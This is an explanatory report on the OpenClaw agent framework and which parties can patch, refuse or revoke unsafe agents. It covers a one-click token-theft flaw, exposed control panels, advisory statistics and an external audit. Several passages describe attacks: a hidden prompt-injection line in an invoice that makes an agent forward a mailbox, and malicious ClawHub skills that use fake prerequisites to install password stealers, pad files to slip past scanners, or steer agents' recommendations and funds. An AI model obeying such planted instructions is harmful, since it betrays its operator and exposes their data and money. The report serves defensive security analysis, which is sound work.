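# Who can fix an open-source AI agent when its framework, model and host belong to different parties

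## The parts of an open-source agent and who controls each

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and an ordinary program, called the framework or harness, carries them out. The framework also builds the text that goes to the model and keeps a memory between conversations. If the framework is open-source, anyone may download the code, change it and run it on their own machine. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the framework sends it requests over an API, an interface through which one program calls another. Some people instead use an open-weight model, whose files they can download and run without the developer's servers.

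A running agent therefore depends on several parties. It can be unsafe because of a flaw in the framework, a malicious add-on or a model that follows instructions from the wrong person. Somebody then has to change one of the agent's parts, but whoever notices the problem often controls a different part.

### OpenClaw and its maintainers

The agent framework that drew the most attention in 2026 was OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through changes to the title line of its front page in the project's version history. It began as Warelay on 24 November 2025, became CLAWDIS in December and took the name Clawdbot in January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives Clawdbot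 as the first name, a mistake that accounts of the project's history often make. Clawdbot was a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change. The project became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. In the post announcing the last name, Steinberger counted over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub and said the project had outgrown what he could maintain alone.

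OpenClaw's maintainers, the people who write and release its code, now work under a nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation. When OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, and his colleagues introduced the Foundation in July 2026, they listed a small paid staff and a larger group of volunteers. Steinberger had joined OpenAI earlier that year and still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions. OpenAI is also a major donor, and the Chinese company Tencent has supplied full-time maintainers for security work. NVIDIA is a packager, meaning a company that distributes the framework in its own installer or product. Its NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's open-weight models. OpenAI, a model provider, therefore employs the lead maintainer of a framework that also works with its competitors' models. However, neither OpenAI nor the Foundation can take back the published code, because its MIT licence lets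 anyone copy and alter it.

### The path of one message

Suppose an operator, the person who sets up and runs a particular agent, asks it over Telegram to find a March invoice and send it to an accountant.

The request first passes through the messaging company's servers. The company can see which accounts message each other and when, and it can read the text unless the app encrypts it end to end. It can also close the agent's account, which stops the agent from communicating through that account but leaves it running.

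On the operator's side, an adapter for Telegram picks up the message, checks the sender against a list of permitted people and passes it to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway as a single long-running process, one per machine, that manages every messaging connection. The gateway also holds the agent's settings and credentials. Whoever controls the gateway controls the agent, so the operator can block a sender here or stop the process. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them.

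Next the framework assembles the prompt. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, it combines a base text written by the maintainers with files from the operator's workspace, including one for the agent's personality (SOUL.md), one about the user and, if it exists, one for long-term memory. On every turn it adds these files again, along with a list of available skills, which are add-ons containing instructions, and often code, that teach an agent a task. Many skills come from strangers through ClawHub, the project's public registry. Suwansathit and colleagues say whole skill files enter the prompt at the start of a session, while the maintainers say only a name, a summary and a file location do, and the model opens the full text when it needs it. The difference matters little for security, because either way the framework treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions, and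 the skill's author has in effect written part of the prompt.

The maintainers also put a short safety passage into that prompt, telling the model not to seek power or get around oversight. They call such passages advisory. The passages can influence the model, but only code outside the model can stop it, and OpenClaw's operators can switch the code-based controls off. Up to this point, only the host, the party whose machine runs the agent, has seen the prompt. The registry has at most a record that somebody once installed a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, its install counts come only from users who have logged in and have not disabled reporting.

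The agent then sends its prompt to the model provider, which receives the operator's request along with the conversation so far, the memory and any files or tool results the agent has read during the turn. No other outsider sees so much of what the agent is doing and why. The provider can train or instruct its model to refuse a request, block it with a filter, or cancel the customer's key. But it sees only text, and learns whether a command ran only when the result comes back in a later request. It also has little hold over the operator. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw's design lets an operator substitute another model without changing the rest of the framework. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, no provider can see or stop anything. If the operator instead rents access to such a model from an inference host, a company that serves models often made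 by others, the host sees what a provider would see and can likewise block requests or cut off access.

The model's answer may be plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file, open a web page or run a command. Some tools belong to yet another party, whose server the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The framework intercepts each call before it runs. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* specifies that a plug-in can block the call and that no later plug-in can undo the block. The operator can also limit commands to an approved list or require a human to confirm them.

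By default, though, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval prompts, according to its *Security trust model*. The project's security site describes the opposite default, in which the framework denies unlisted commands and asks the user. This report follows the *Security trust model* because it is the more recent document, from September 2026, and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, from the same month, describes the same default.

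Finally, the command runs. It can run in a sandbox, an isolated container that has no network access in its standard configuration, but sandboxing is also off by default, and without it the command has free access to the machine. On a laptop, the host and operator are the same person. On a rented server, the host is a cloud company, which can watch traffic and, where it manages the installation for its customer, the running processes. It can also cut the connection or shut the server down, but it cannot easily tell why a command ran. If the March invoice contained a hidden line telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the resulting email would look like any other the agent sends. Such a line is a prompt injection, text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the framework also has no basis for distinguishing a tool call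 that an attacker induced from one the operator wanted.

The command's result goes back to the model, which may output another command. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. The gateway sends that reply to Telegram, and the framework stores the transcript on the host. One message can start a long series of commands, and the default time limit for a run is 48 hours.

An installed copy of the OpenClaw framework normally contacts the maintainers' server once a day to check for a newer version. According to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*, the request includes the installed version and a few technical facts about the machine, such as its operating system. OpenClaw's telemetry service adds an approximate location, down to the city, and keeps the record for three months. It stores no prompts, messages or credentials, and no identifier that would link one day's request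 to the next. Operators can choose to share statistics about the features they use, or turn the daily check off. The server can reply with a version number and a short note to the operator. Unless the operator has enabled automatic updates, the maintainers have no other control over a running copy.

### Patching, refusing and revoking

There are three ways to stop an unsafe agent: patching, refusal and revocation. Patching means changing the code of the framework, a skill or a tool. Refusal means that the model, or a filter in front of it, rejects the agent's request. Revocation means withdrawing something the agent depends on, such as an account, a key, a registry listing or a server.

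| Party | Patch | Refuse | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Write and publish fixes to the framework | Only through advisory text in the prompt | Nothing on a running copy |
| Packager | Its own installer, image or product | Through the model it chooses to bundle | Any service it runs itself |
| Model provider or inference host | Only its own service | Yes | Keys and accounts |
| Host | Only installations it manages | No | Server and network access |
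| Registry | No | No | Skill listings |
| Skill author | The skill | No | The skill's listing |
| Messaging company | No | No | The agent's account |
| Operator | Installs the fixes, or edits the code | Through the choice of model | Any of the operator's own keys, or the whole agent |

A framework's maintainers publish a fix, but each operator may have to install it. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* states that automatic installation is off by default. If an operator has turned it on, the framework waits for current work to finish once an update is due, then counts down one minute and restarts. After 15 minutes, it goes ahead even if work remains. An administrator can postpone the update once, by an hour. An OpenClaw gateway started by hand in a terminal window never updates itself, whatever the setting.

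Refusal needs no cooperation from the operator. When a provider changes its model or filter, the change affects every agent that calls the model, starting with the next request. The developer of an open-weight model may have trained it to refuse certain things, but cannot retrain copies that people have already downloaded. Revocation also works remotely, but it is the least selective of the three, because an agent that loses its key or server stops doing harmless work as well.

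Four measures allow a comparison between, say, a software update and a cancelled account.

Reach is the share of the affected running agents that an action changes. If 100,000 copies contain a flaw and 60,000 have the fix after a month, the patch's reach at that point is 60 per cent. For patches, reach is the same as uptake.

Speed is the time from when a party learns of the problem to when its action takes effect on running agents. For a patch, time to release and time to installation need separate measurements, because a patch that is released quickly may not be installed for months.

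A response to an attack is more precise when it harms fewer people other than the attacker. Cancelling one attacker's key is precise, but blocking every request from a given framework would also stop everyone who uses that framework to sort their email.

Ease of evasion is how little work an operator or attacker must do to carry on as before. Someone who wants to keep a flawed version can decline the update. Someone whose model refuses can try another model, and someone whose account is closed can open a new one, though how hard this is depends on how carefully the company checks its customers.

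Of these, reach is the hardest to know, since no party has a list of running agents. OpenClaw's maintainers could estimate fairly well how far a fix has spread by counting a day's update checks by version, but they would miss operators who have disabled the check, and those operators may well differ from the rest. They also couldn't tell whether a particular machine had ever updated. They have written code to count installations anonymously and report whether updates succeed, but OpenClaw's description of the service treats both features as not yet rolled out. Figures for reach therefore tend to be estimates, often by outsiders who scan the internet and see only the machines that respond.

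### Power, duty and liability

Being able to fix an agent is different from being obliged to. Power, as used so far, means technical control of a part. A duty is an obligation to use that power, and it may come from a statute, a contract or a public promise. Liability is responsibility for paying or answering for harm after it happens, and it can fall on someone who had no means of preventing the harm.

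OpenClaw's maintainers set out the limits of their responsibility in their trust model, which lists prompt injection that bypasses no policy, login or sandbox among the reports they close without action. They also state that running commands without approval prompts is intentional and not a vulnerability by itself. They have a decent case, because no patch to a framework can make a model stop obeying planted text. OpenClaw's creator called this problem unsolved across the industry. The maintainers advise operators to assume that someone will manipulate the model and to limit the damage that could result.

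Framework code can, however, limit the damage. In February 2026 the project's draft threat model, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), rated unauthorised commands on an unsandboxed host as a critical remaining risk and recommended turning the sandbox on by default. It was still off by default in September, though the maintainers could have changed the setting at any time. They chose to ship a personal assistant for one trusted operator, which is easier to use with the sandbox off, so the operator has to turn it on.

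Maintainers who accept a duty to fix flaws set the terms themselves. According to its security site, OpenClaw aims to fix critical flaws within 7 days, high-severity flaws within 30 and medium-severity flaws within 90, with "best effort" for the rest. Reports without a proposed fix go to the back of the queue, which OpenClaw attributes to the volume of machine-generated reports. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories against OpenClaw in eleven weeks, which supports that explanation. The targets are voluntary, and a maintainer can meet all of them while most operators still run the old version.

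The MIT licence provides the software without warranty and disclaims its authors' liability for damage, though how far that disclaimer holds depends on local law. An operator whose agent is manipulated into emailing a client's files to a stranger may be held responsible, but cannot retrain the model and usually cannot write the patch that would have contained the failure.

### One company holding every part

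An open-source agent would be easier to fix if a single company wrote the framework, trained the model, ran the servers and approved the add-ons. The company could install a patch on its own machines, and every user would have it at their next request. It would see both the prompt and the command, so it could trace a bad action to the document that caused it and suspend the account responsible. Users would also find it harder to get around the model's refusals, because they could not switch the product to a different model.

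The drawback of this arrangement is that users give up the control promised in OpenClaw's slogan, "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." A company that can repair every agent overnight can also read what every agent reads. If the company is slow, or does not regard the behaviour as a fault, its users have to wait, whereas anyone with the skill can fix their own copy of OpenClaw and publish the result.

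A company can make both an agent's model and its application without running the model. Anthropic makes the Claude models and a desktop application for using them, but a business can have the application call the models through Google's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* explains that conversations then go only to the cloud service the customer has configured. Anthropic gets no prompts from the application in this setup, though it still receives a small amount of operational data by default, such as crash reports.

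## OpenClaw's security patches and the installations that did not take them

On 29 January 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers released version 2026.1.29, which fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let an attacker take over an agent after its operator clicked a single link. The flaw was in the framework's own code, so the maintainers could fix it without anyone's help. But operators had to install the update themselves, and eleven days later most of the copies visible on the internet still appeared to be running older versions.

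### The one-click flaw

OpenClaw's gateway identifies its operator by a token, which works like a password. The control panel, a web page for managing the agent, uses this token to connect to the gateway. An attacker could craft a link that made the panel send them the token. According to HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*, the attacker then had full control of the agent, along with any keys and logged-in accounts it could use. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The release that fixed it also repaired two other serious flaws, one in the Mac application and one that allowed an agent to break out of its sandbox.

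No other party could have repaired the control panel for everyone. A model provider might have refused some of the thief's later requests, but those requests would have come from the operator's own gateway with the operator's authority. A host could have blocked outside connections to the machine, but this would have locked out operators who manage their agents remotely.

Strangers could get into some agents without any such trick. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet on 25 January, four days before the fix. The researcher read the credentials of connected applications from the agent's configuration file, then got full administrator rights inside the agent's container by typing requests into the chat window. The weakness was mostly in how people had set up their agents. The maintainers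 tightened the gateway's authentication check the next day, but that change, too, protected only those who installed it.

### Counting the agents left behind

On 9 February SecurityScorecard, a company that sells security ratings, published the first large count of exposed agents. It found 40,214 on 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review of the scan against OpenClaw's source code, the company searched the internet for fingerprints of three versions of the control panel's icon, which changed as the project changed its name. It also searched security certificates and domain records for the project's names. The reviewer matched two of the three fingerprints to files in the current code and judged the method sound.

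The company could not log in to these machines to read their version numbers, so the widely repeated figure that 78 per cent ran older versions is inferred from the panels' titles. Of the exposed panels, 39.5 per cent still had the title "Clawdbot Control", 38.5 per cent had "Moltbot Control", and the remaining 22 per cent had the OpenClaw name. The OpenClaw name and the January fixes were released within about a day of each other, so an older title is good evidence of an unpatched copy. Strobes, a security company, says more cautiously that the 78 per cent are "likely" to be running versions from before the patch.

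If the titles are a fair guide, at most about 22 per cent of exposed agents had the patch after eleven days. The true uptake was probably lower, because anyone who first installed OpenClaw in February got the new version and raised the share of patched agents without updating an old copy. If half of the roughly 8,800 panels with the new name were fresh installations, only about 4,400 of some 35,800 older ones had updated, or 12 per cent. Users whose agents were not exposed could have done better, since people who leave a control panel open to the internet may well be slower to update. Some of the old panels must also have belonged to experiments that nobody was using any more.

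Reports of the scan also give inconsistent figures for how many agents were vulnerable. Both Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent and count 12,812 agents open to remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on the machine. But 12,812 is 32 per cent of the 40,214 agents and, even if each sat at its own address, only 45 per cent of the 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard must have either included other kinds of weakness in the 63 per cent or divided by a smaller group, perhaps the agents it could test.

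The other share, 35.4 per cent, comes from a later count. *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, from SecurityScorecard, reports the percentage, and HEAL Security gives the numbers behind it, 15,200 addresses open to remote code execution out of 42,900. This is the better figure to quote because both the numerator and the denominator are known, but it is hard to reconcile with the 78 per cent. If that many agents lacked the January fixes, more than 35 per cent should have been open to takeover. SecurityScorecard may have wanted stronger evidence than an old title before it counted an agent as open to remote code execution.

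The company first linked 549 exposed agents to earlier breaches and later 53,300, a nearly hundredfold increase that new break-ins are unlikely to explain. Strobes describes the larger number as agents on infrastructure with a history in breach data. An address at a cloud company can have that history because of a previous customer, so the number does not mean that attackers had taken over 53,300 agents.

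Patching normally shrinks the number of exposed machines after a first scan. Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat intelligence, said that OpenClaw's number was rising instead, because people were installing new copies faster than others secured old ones. The company published its first total on 9 February. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, an article from the same day, gives a live count more than three times as high. Some of the increase may reflect longer scanning, and the count is not broken down by version.

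### Who left the panels open

SecurityScorecard blamed much of the exposure on the framework itself, which it said accepted connections from every network "out of the box". If so, the maintainers could have prevented most of it by changing one default. The reviewer of the scan objected that this was true of only one way of installing OpenClaw. A copy installed from the command line accepted connections only from its own machine. The configuration supplied for Docker, a common program for running software in containers, opened the panel to the local network because containers need to communicate with the machine they run on. In the version the reviewer examined, the gateway also would not start on a network without a token or password.

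The objection is right about the February code, but the reviewer examined version 2026.2.6-3, and most of the exposed agents were running older versions. The reviewer concedes that SecurityScorecard's description may fit those versions better. The analysis also lists human confirmation of tool calls among the default protections, which conflicts with the maintainers' later statement that commands run on the host without approval prompts. Several parties probably share responsibility for the open panels: the maintainers for the Docker configuration and the weaker early checks, operators for ignoring the warnings, and whoever supplied the server templates, judging by how many agents were hosted at a few cloud companies.

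### Hundreds of further flaws

An operator who installed the January fix and then stopped updating would soon have been out of date again. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April: 73 in a first wave, 150 in the last twelve days of February and 247 more by mid-April. By 15 May the number had reached 602.

Outsiders using AI tools found many of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, reports that his company's automated system found 15 of the first 73 disclosed, including one critical and nine high-severity. In most cases, OpenClaw failed to establish whether a caller had permission to use the agent. The critical vulnerability let an anonymous telephone caller reach an agent and its tools. AISLE sells this kind of analysis and has an interest in the ranking, but it also helped fix what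 it found. Fort writes that all 15 now have patches.

On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Reporters had labelled 109 of the 1,309 critical, and the maintainers rejected 95 of those. Typical rejected reports were that an agent runs commands, or that someone who already has the token can misuse it. Steinberger wrote that a project can absorb five advisories a year but that "fifteen times a day breaks the process". The maintainers decide what counts as invalid under a trust model they wrote, so the 746 include some disagreements about design as well as mistakes.

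Suwansathit and colleagues also sorted the 470 advisories by the part of the agent they concerned. The table's last column adds the party that controls each part.

| Part of the agent | Advisories | Share | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | Maintainers |
| Channels (messaging adapters) | 119 | 25.3% | Maintainers |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | Maintainers |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | Maintainers |
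| Containers | 39 | 8.3% | Maintainers, and whoever configures the container |
| Skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% | Maintainers, registry and skill authors |
| Prompt and memory | 11 | 2.3% | Maintainers, and in part the model provider |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% | Maintainers and host |
| Model interface | 2 | 0.4% | Maintainers and model provider |
| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% | Maintainers |

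The first four rows cover 386 advisories, or 82 per cent, all of which the maintainers can fix by changing their own code. Of these, 119 concern channels. OpenClaw had 15 adapters for messaging services, and each separately checked who may talk to the agent. Several relied on details that users can change, such as a display name, so a stranger could pass for a permitted person. A maintainer can fix this by making the adapter check a permanent account number, which neither a model provider nor a cloud company can do.

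Patches are less effective against the problems in the 39 container advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the framework did not enforce isolation itself and that the strength of a sandbox depended on how the underlying container software was configured. A maintainer can ship a safer configuration or reject a dangerous one, but an operator who gives the container access to the whole disk undoes most of the benefit. The 28 advisories about skills and plug-ins cover both the system that distributes them and malicious skills, which a registry can delist.

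The table is much better evidence of how the maintainers' own work divides up than of how much of what goes wrong with agents is theirs to fix. The 82 per cent figure can't be applied to all agent failures, because people file an advisory with the project whose code they think is faulty, and advisories filed with a framework will therefore mostly concern the framework. If a model follows a hidden instruction in an email, there may be no faulty line of code to report, and OpenClaw's maintainers close such reports unless the attack also gets past a technical control. Models may therefore have caused more than two problems, even though only two advisories concern the model interface. A cloud company's careless server template would not appear among the advisories either.

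Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied a narrower set of 446 advisories about source code to see whether the same mistakes recurred. They wrote search rules based on the earliest 229 advisories and tested them on the 217 later ones. With one code-scanning program, their rules caught 66.8 per cent of the later flaws, compared with 21.7 per cent for the program's standard rules. With another, they caught 75.1 per cent, compared with 13.8. Most of the later flaws therefore resembled earlier ones closely enough for a program to spot, and the maintainers could have found many of them before an outsider did. This would have taken a lot of work, because on current code the rules also raised many false alarms that people had to sort through by hand.

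Zhang and colleagues also explain that a faulty framework can undermine a model and sandbox that work correctly. A model may refuse a dangerous request, but the refusal has no effect if the framework misreads it, and a sandbox can't contain a command that the framework sends around it. Suwansathit and colleagues add that three flaws, each rated only moderate or high in severity, together gave an attacker a complete route to running commands on the host. An operator who installs only the fixes rated critical can therefore remain exposed to an attack that is just as serious.

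### The Trail of Bits audit

By late summer, outside help had become more organised. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited OpenClaw under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the firm's engineers check each finding before it reaches a project's maintainers, which avoids sending them more bad reports, and then help to write the patch. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws, none of them critical. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The fixes went into version 2026.8.1, known as OpenClaw 2.0, and into 2026.7.33, a long-term-support release for operators who want repairs without new features.

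The account appeared on 21 September, about three weeks after 2.0, so operators who updated promptly were protected before the findings became public. An attacker could have compared the old and new code during those weeks, but finding the 24 security fixes among more than 16,000 sets of changes would have been laborious.

Several of the flaws arose because the framework checked a permission once and acted on it later without checking again. Suppose an operator lets a colleague use the agent, and the colleague starts an overnight task. The operator withdraws the colleague's access that evening. If the framework checked access only when the task began, the agent will keep reading files and sending messages for the colleague, though the list of users may show that the access has been withdrawn. According to ClawBeat, the lesson from the audit was that the framework must check again while a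 task is running, so that withdrawing access also stops work in progress.

The release notes for OpenClaw 2.0, *v2026.8.1*, describe several changes of this kind. Removing a device now ends its old connection, and cancelling a task discards any approvals still waiting. Operators can also let a scheduled task repeat an approved command without asking each time. Withdrawing that permission blocks the task's next attempt to start the command, but a command already running may still finish. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that a person who has lost access to a shared conversation may briefly still see it as available, until the page refreshes or the gateway rejects what they try to do.

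### Defaults in OpenClaw 2.0

The maintainers changed the installer in 2.0 to address the open panels of January. The installer now stops before it changes anything if the installation would put OpenClaw on a network without authentication. This protects every new operator, including those who have never heard of the problem, but it doesn't help servers that were set up in the winter and then abandoned.

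Other protections, including the sandbox, remained optional. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register, adds that a new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk. The store lets the agent pass a credential to a service without showing it to the model, but anyone who can read the operator's files may be able to read the credentials too.

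Changing a default also doesn't necessarily change existing agents. With 2.0, an operator can limit each conversation to reading files, for instance, or to working within one folder. According to OpenClaw, conversations from before the update keep their earlier permissions unless somebody sets a new mode. The maintainers chose this because agents that suddenly lost permissions would stop doing the jobs their operators relied on. But it means that an operator can install the update, be counted as patched, and still have an agent with its old, wider permissions.

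OpenClaw's default settings are easy to misjudge, as Steinberger's own writing shows. *Agents of Chaos*, published in February by twenty researchers, describes two weeks of attacks on six OpenClaw agents. Steinberger complained on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had switched off guardrails, given the agents broad access to the command line and used no sandbox, then presented the results "as if this is what users get out of the box". He has a point about the guardrails. But OpenClaw's defaults include neither approval prompts nor a sandbox, so the agents' command-line access and lack of a sandbox were close to what a new user gets.

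### Who pays for the fixes

For OpenClaw's first months, Steinberger alone published its releases, including its patches, until another employee of the OpenClaw Foundation joined him. In mid-February, he joined OpenAI, and the project began moving to a foundation that OpenAI would continue to support. Fort counted 3,400 proposed code changes awaiting a decision at the time. The move took months, and in the spring Steinberger was still writing that the foundation was coming together.

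The money and labour come largely from companies that use OpenClaw or sell something that works with it. OpenAI donates, pays for the project's use of its models, and supplies a tool that searches the code for flaws. Steinberger runs a team at OpenAI called Claw Labs. NVIDIA contributed engineers, Tencent gave the project direct contact with its security team, and Microsoft and GitHub helped through a fund for open-source security. Most of the other maintainers have day jobs elsewhere.

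These sponsors have influenced which problems get attention. Steinberger wrote that most of the hardening addresses threats to agents with several users, which most people running OpenClaw will never face, and that the team did the work because companies now depend on OpenClaw. He also admitted that some fixes removed features from ordinary users whose single-machine setups had been fine. The fixes are no worse for this, and a volunteer project could hardly have handled 1,309 reports in less than four months. But sponsors can only pay for patches to be made, and installing them still depends on each machine's owner.

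### How updates reach operators

OpenClaw has four release channels, and an operator's choice among them affects how fast a fix arrives. *Release channels* recommends the stable channel for most users. The beta channel delivers test versions earlier, and the development channel follows the code as programmers change it. The fourth, extended-stable, stays on an older monthly version that the maintainers still support.

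On the stable channel, an operator who has turned on automatic updates gets each new version after a deliberate delay, so that a faulty release does not reach every machine at once. In May, OpenClaw's documented settings were a 6-hour wait followed by a random delay of up to 12 more hours. A fix should therefore reach such an agent within about 18 hours, provided the agent is switched on and the update works. By comparison, most of the agents in SecurityScorecard's scan were still behind after eleven days.

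The extended-stable channel never installs updates by itself, whatever the operator's settings. OpenClaw says an agent on this channel can check for a new version at startup and every 24 hours afterwards, but it only displays a notice. If the long-term-support release with the Trail of Bits fixes ships on this channel, as its description suggests, the cautious operators who chose it must install those fixes by hand. A company with an administrator may do so the same day, but a small business that picked the channel because it sounded safe may not.

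Operators have good reasons to leave automatic updates off. An agent that restarts itself can interrupt work, and anyone who gained control of the release process could send malicious code to every machine that installs updates automatically. TechSpot also reports complaints through July from users whose OpenClaw gateway failed to start after an update. After such a failure, waiting a week before installing the next update is sensible for reliability, but it weakens security by delaying patches.

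OpenClaw released new versions so often that operators who hesitated to update quickly fell behind. The team reported on OpenClaw's blog that it had made 106 releases in the project's first 230 days, about one every two days. An operator who updated by hand once a month would have skipped about fourteen versions each time. Then almost seven weeks passed without a release while the team prepared 2.0. The team wanted to be sure that people could upgrade existing agents without breaking them, but a security fix finished early in that period would have had to wait with everything else.

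Little is known about how many operators have since updated. SecurityScorecard's February breakdown by panel title appears to be the most recent public evidence of uptake by version, and it covers only agents visible from the internet. The method is also much less useful now, because every version since the end of January has been called OpenClaw. A panel's title therefore can't be used to tell a copy from February from one with the Trail of Bits fixes.

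## Malicious skills in the ClawHub registry

Updating OpenClaw's own code cannot repair a skill that its author designed to do harm. In January 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub without a security review. Attackers began publishing malicious skills there in the last week of the month, while the project was going through two name changes.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

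Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious software packages, found at least 14 harmful skills uploaded between 27 and 29 January. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) puts the number above 230 by 1 February, counting skills on both GitHub and ClawHub.

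Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, then audited all 2,857 skills in the registry with the help of an OpenClaw agent, confirming each finding himself. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), written in the agent's voice, lists 341 malicious skills, or 12 per cent of the registry. Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. A separate analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, *ClawHavoc*, dates the discovery to 1 February.

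Most of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, or trackers for finance and social media. Their documentation looked professional but included instructions to first install a "prerequisite" that was actually malware. On a Mac it was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to copy saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows it was a program that could record keystrokes. These skills did no damage until the user, or the agent on the user's behalf, installed the prerequisite. Two skills outside the main campaign required no prerequisite. Their author had hidden a back door in code that otherwise seemed to work, and it opened whenever the agent used the skill as intended.

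Later counts are hard to reconcile. Koi had found 824 malicious skills by 16 February, but the registry had grown to over 10,700, so their share had fallen to about 8 per cent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Antiy had already attributed at least 1,184 to twelve publisher accounts by 5 February, including 677 to a single account. ClawHub had held only 2,857 skills a few days earlier, so Antiy may have included deleted listings or counted several versions of the same skill. Koi's first count is the safest to quote, because Koi listed every skill in it by name. If Antiy's attribution is right, banning twelve accounts would have dealt with more than a thousand skills, though the people behind them could have published again from new accounts after waiting a week.

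Koi sent ClawHub its full list for removal, but ClawHub did not remove all the skills at once. According to Snyk, another security company, ClawHub removed a skill on 3 February that imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool. Snyk then found a variant still online with nearly 100 installations. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, later wrote that ClawHub had either removed the skills used in these early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

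Attackers adapted within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two accounts that contained no harmful code. Each told its user to install a tool from a website that imitated OpenClaw's and contained the malware. Vercel, which hosted the site, had taken it offline by 9 February. This protected people who had installed one of the skills but had not yet followed the link, whom ClawHub could not have protected by delisting anything. However, Unit 42 found that the server supplying the malware was still in use more than three months after researchers first exposed it, so its host had evidently not shut it down.

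### Skills that passed the scanners

ClawHub had begun to scan skills by then. In February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that runs files past dozens of antivirus programs, would check everything published on ClawHub. VirusTotal also has a language model read each skill's instructions and scripts and summarise what they do. ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw also appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security firm Dvuln, as lead security adviser. O'Reilly had carried out a demonstration attack on ClawHub.

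Unit 42 looked for harmful skills that still got through between February and May, and found five that anyone could download. One account published two of them on 17 May as assistants for TradingView, a website for traders. Both used ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite, with a new server and a different password stealer for Macs. ClawHub's audit gave one a "Pass" and had no verdict on the other.

When the press reported the findings in June, headlines counted only these two Mac password stealers (e.g. Fadilpašić, 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*), but a third skill, omnicogg, also delivered one, called Atomic Stealer. Unit 42 listed omnicogg separately because of how it avoided detection. Its author had added 22 megabytes of filler to one file, and many scanners skip files that large. Another security company, JFrog, had described omnicogg publicly in March, but ClawHub still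 offered it in mid-May.

The remaining two skills contained no password stealer. One, money-radar, gave financial advice and steered every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for a token launch. The operator could buy the token first and sell it to outsiders at a higher price. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

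### Why an agent follows a skill

A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products now use it.

Li and colleagues trace most of the danger to the trust that frameworks place in skill files. The prompt does not mark a skill's instructions as coming from a third party. If the skill includes a script, the framework runs it with the user's permissions unless a sandbox restricts it, and the model receives only the script's output. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack using a skill that claimed to make animated images. The skill returned a normal result to the agent while its script downloaded and ran ransomware.

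Installing a skill also grants much broader permission than it appears to. A person who installs an image converter has read a short description, but the skill can then direct the agent to do anything the agent can do, in every later session. The permission is tied to the skill's name rather than a particular version, so it still applies if the author later changes the contents. Authors can declare which tools a skill needs, but the standard doesn't require frameworks to enforce the declaration. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies it, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

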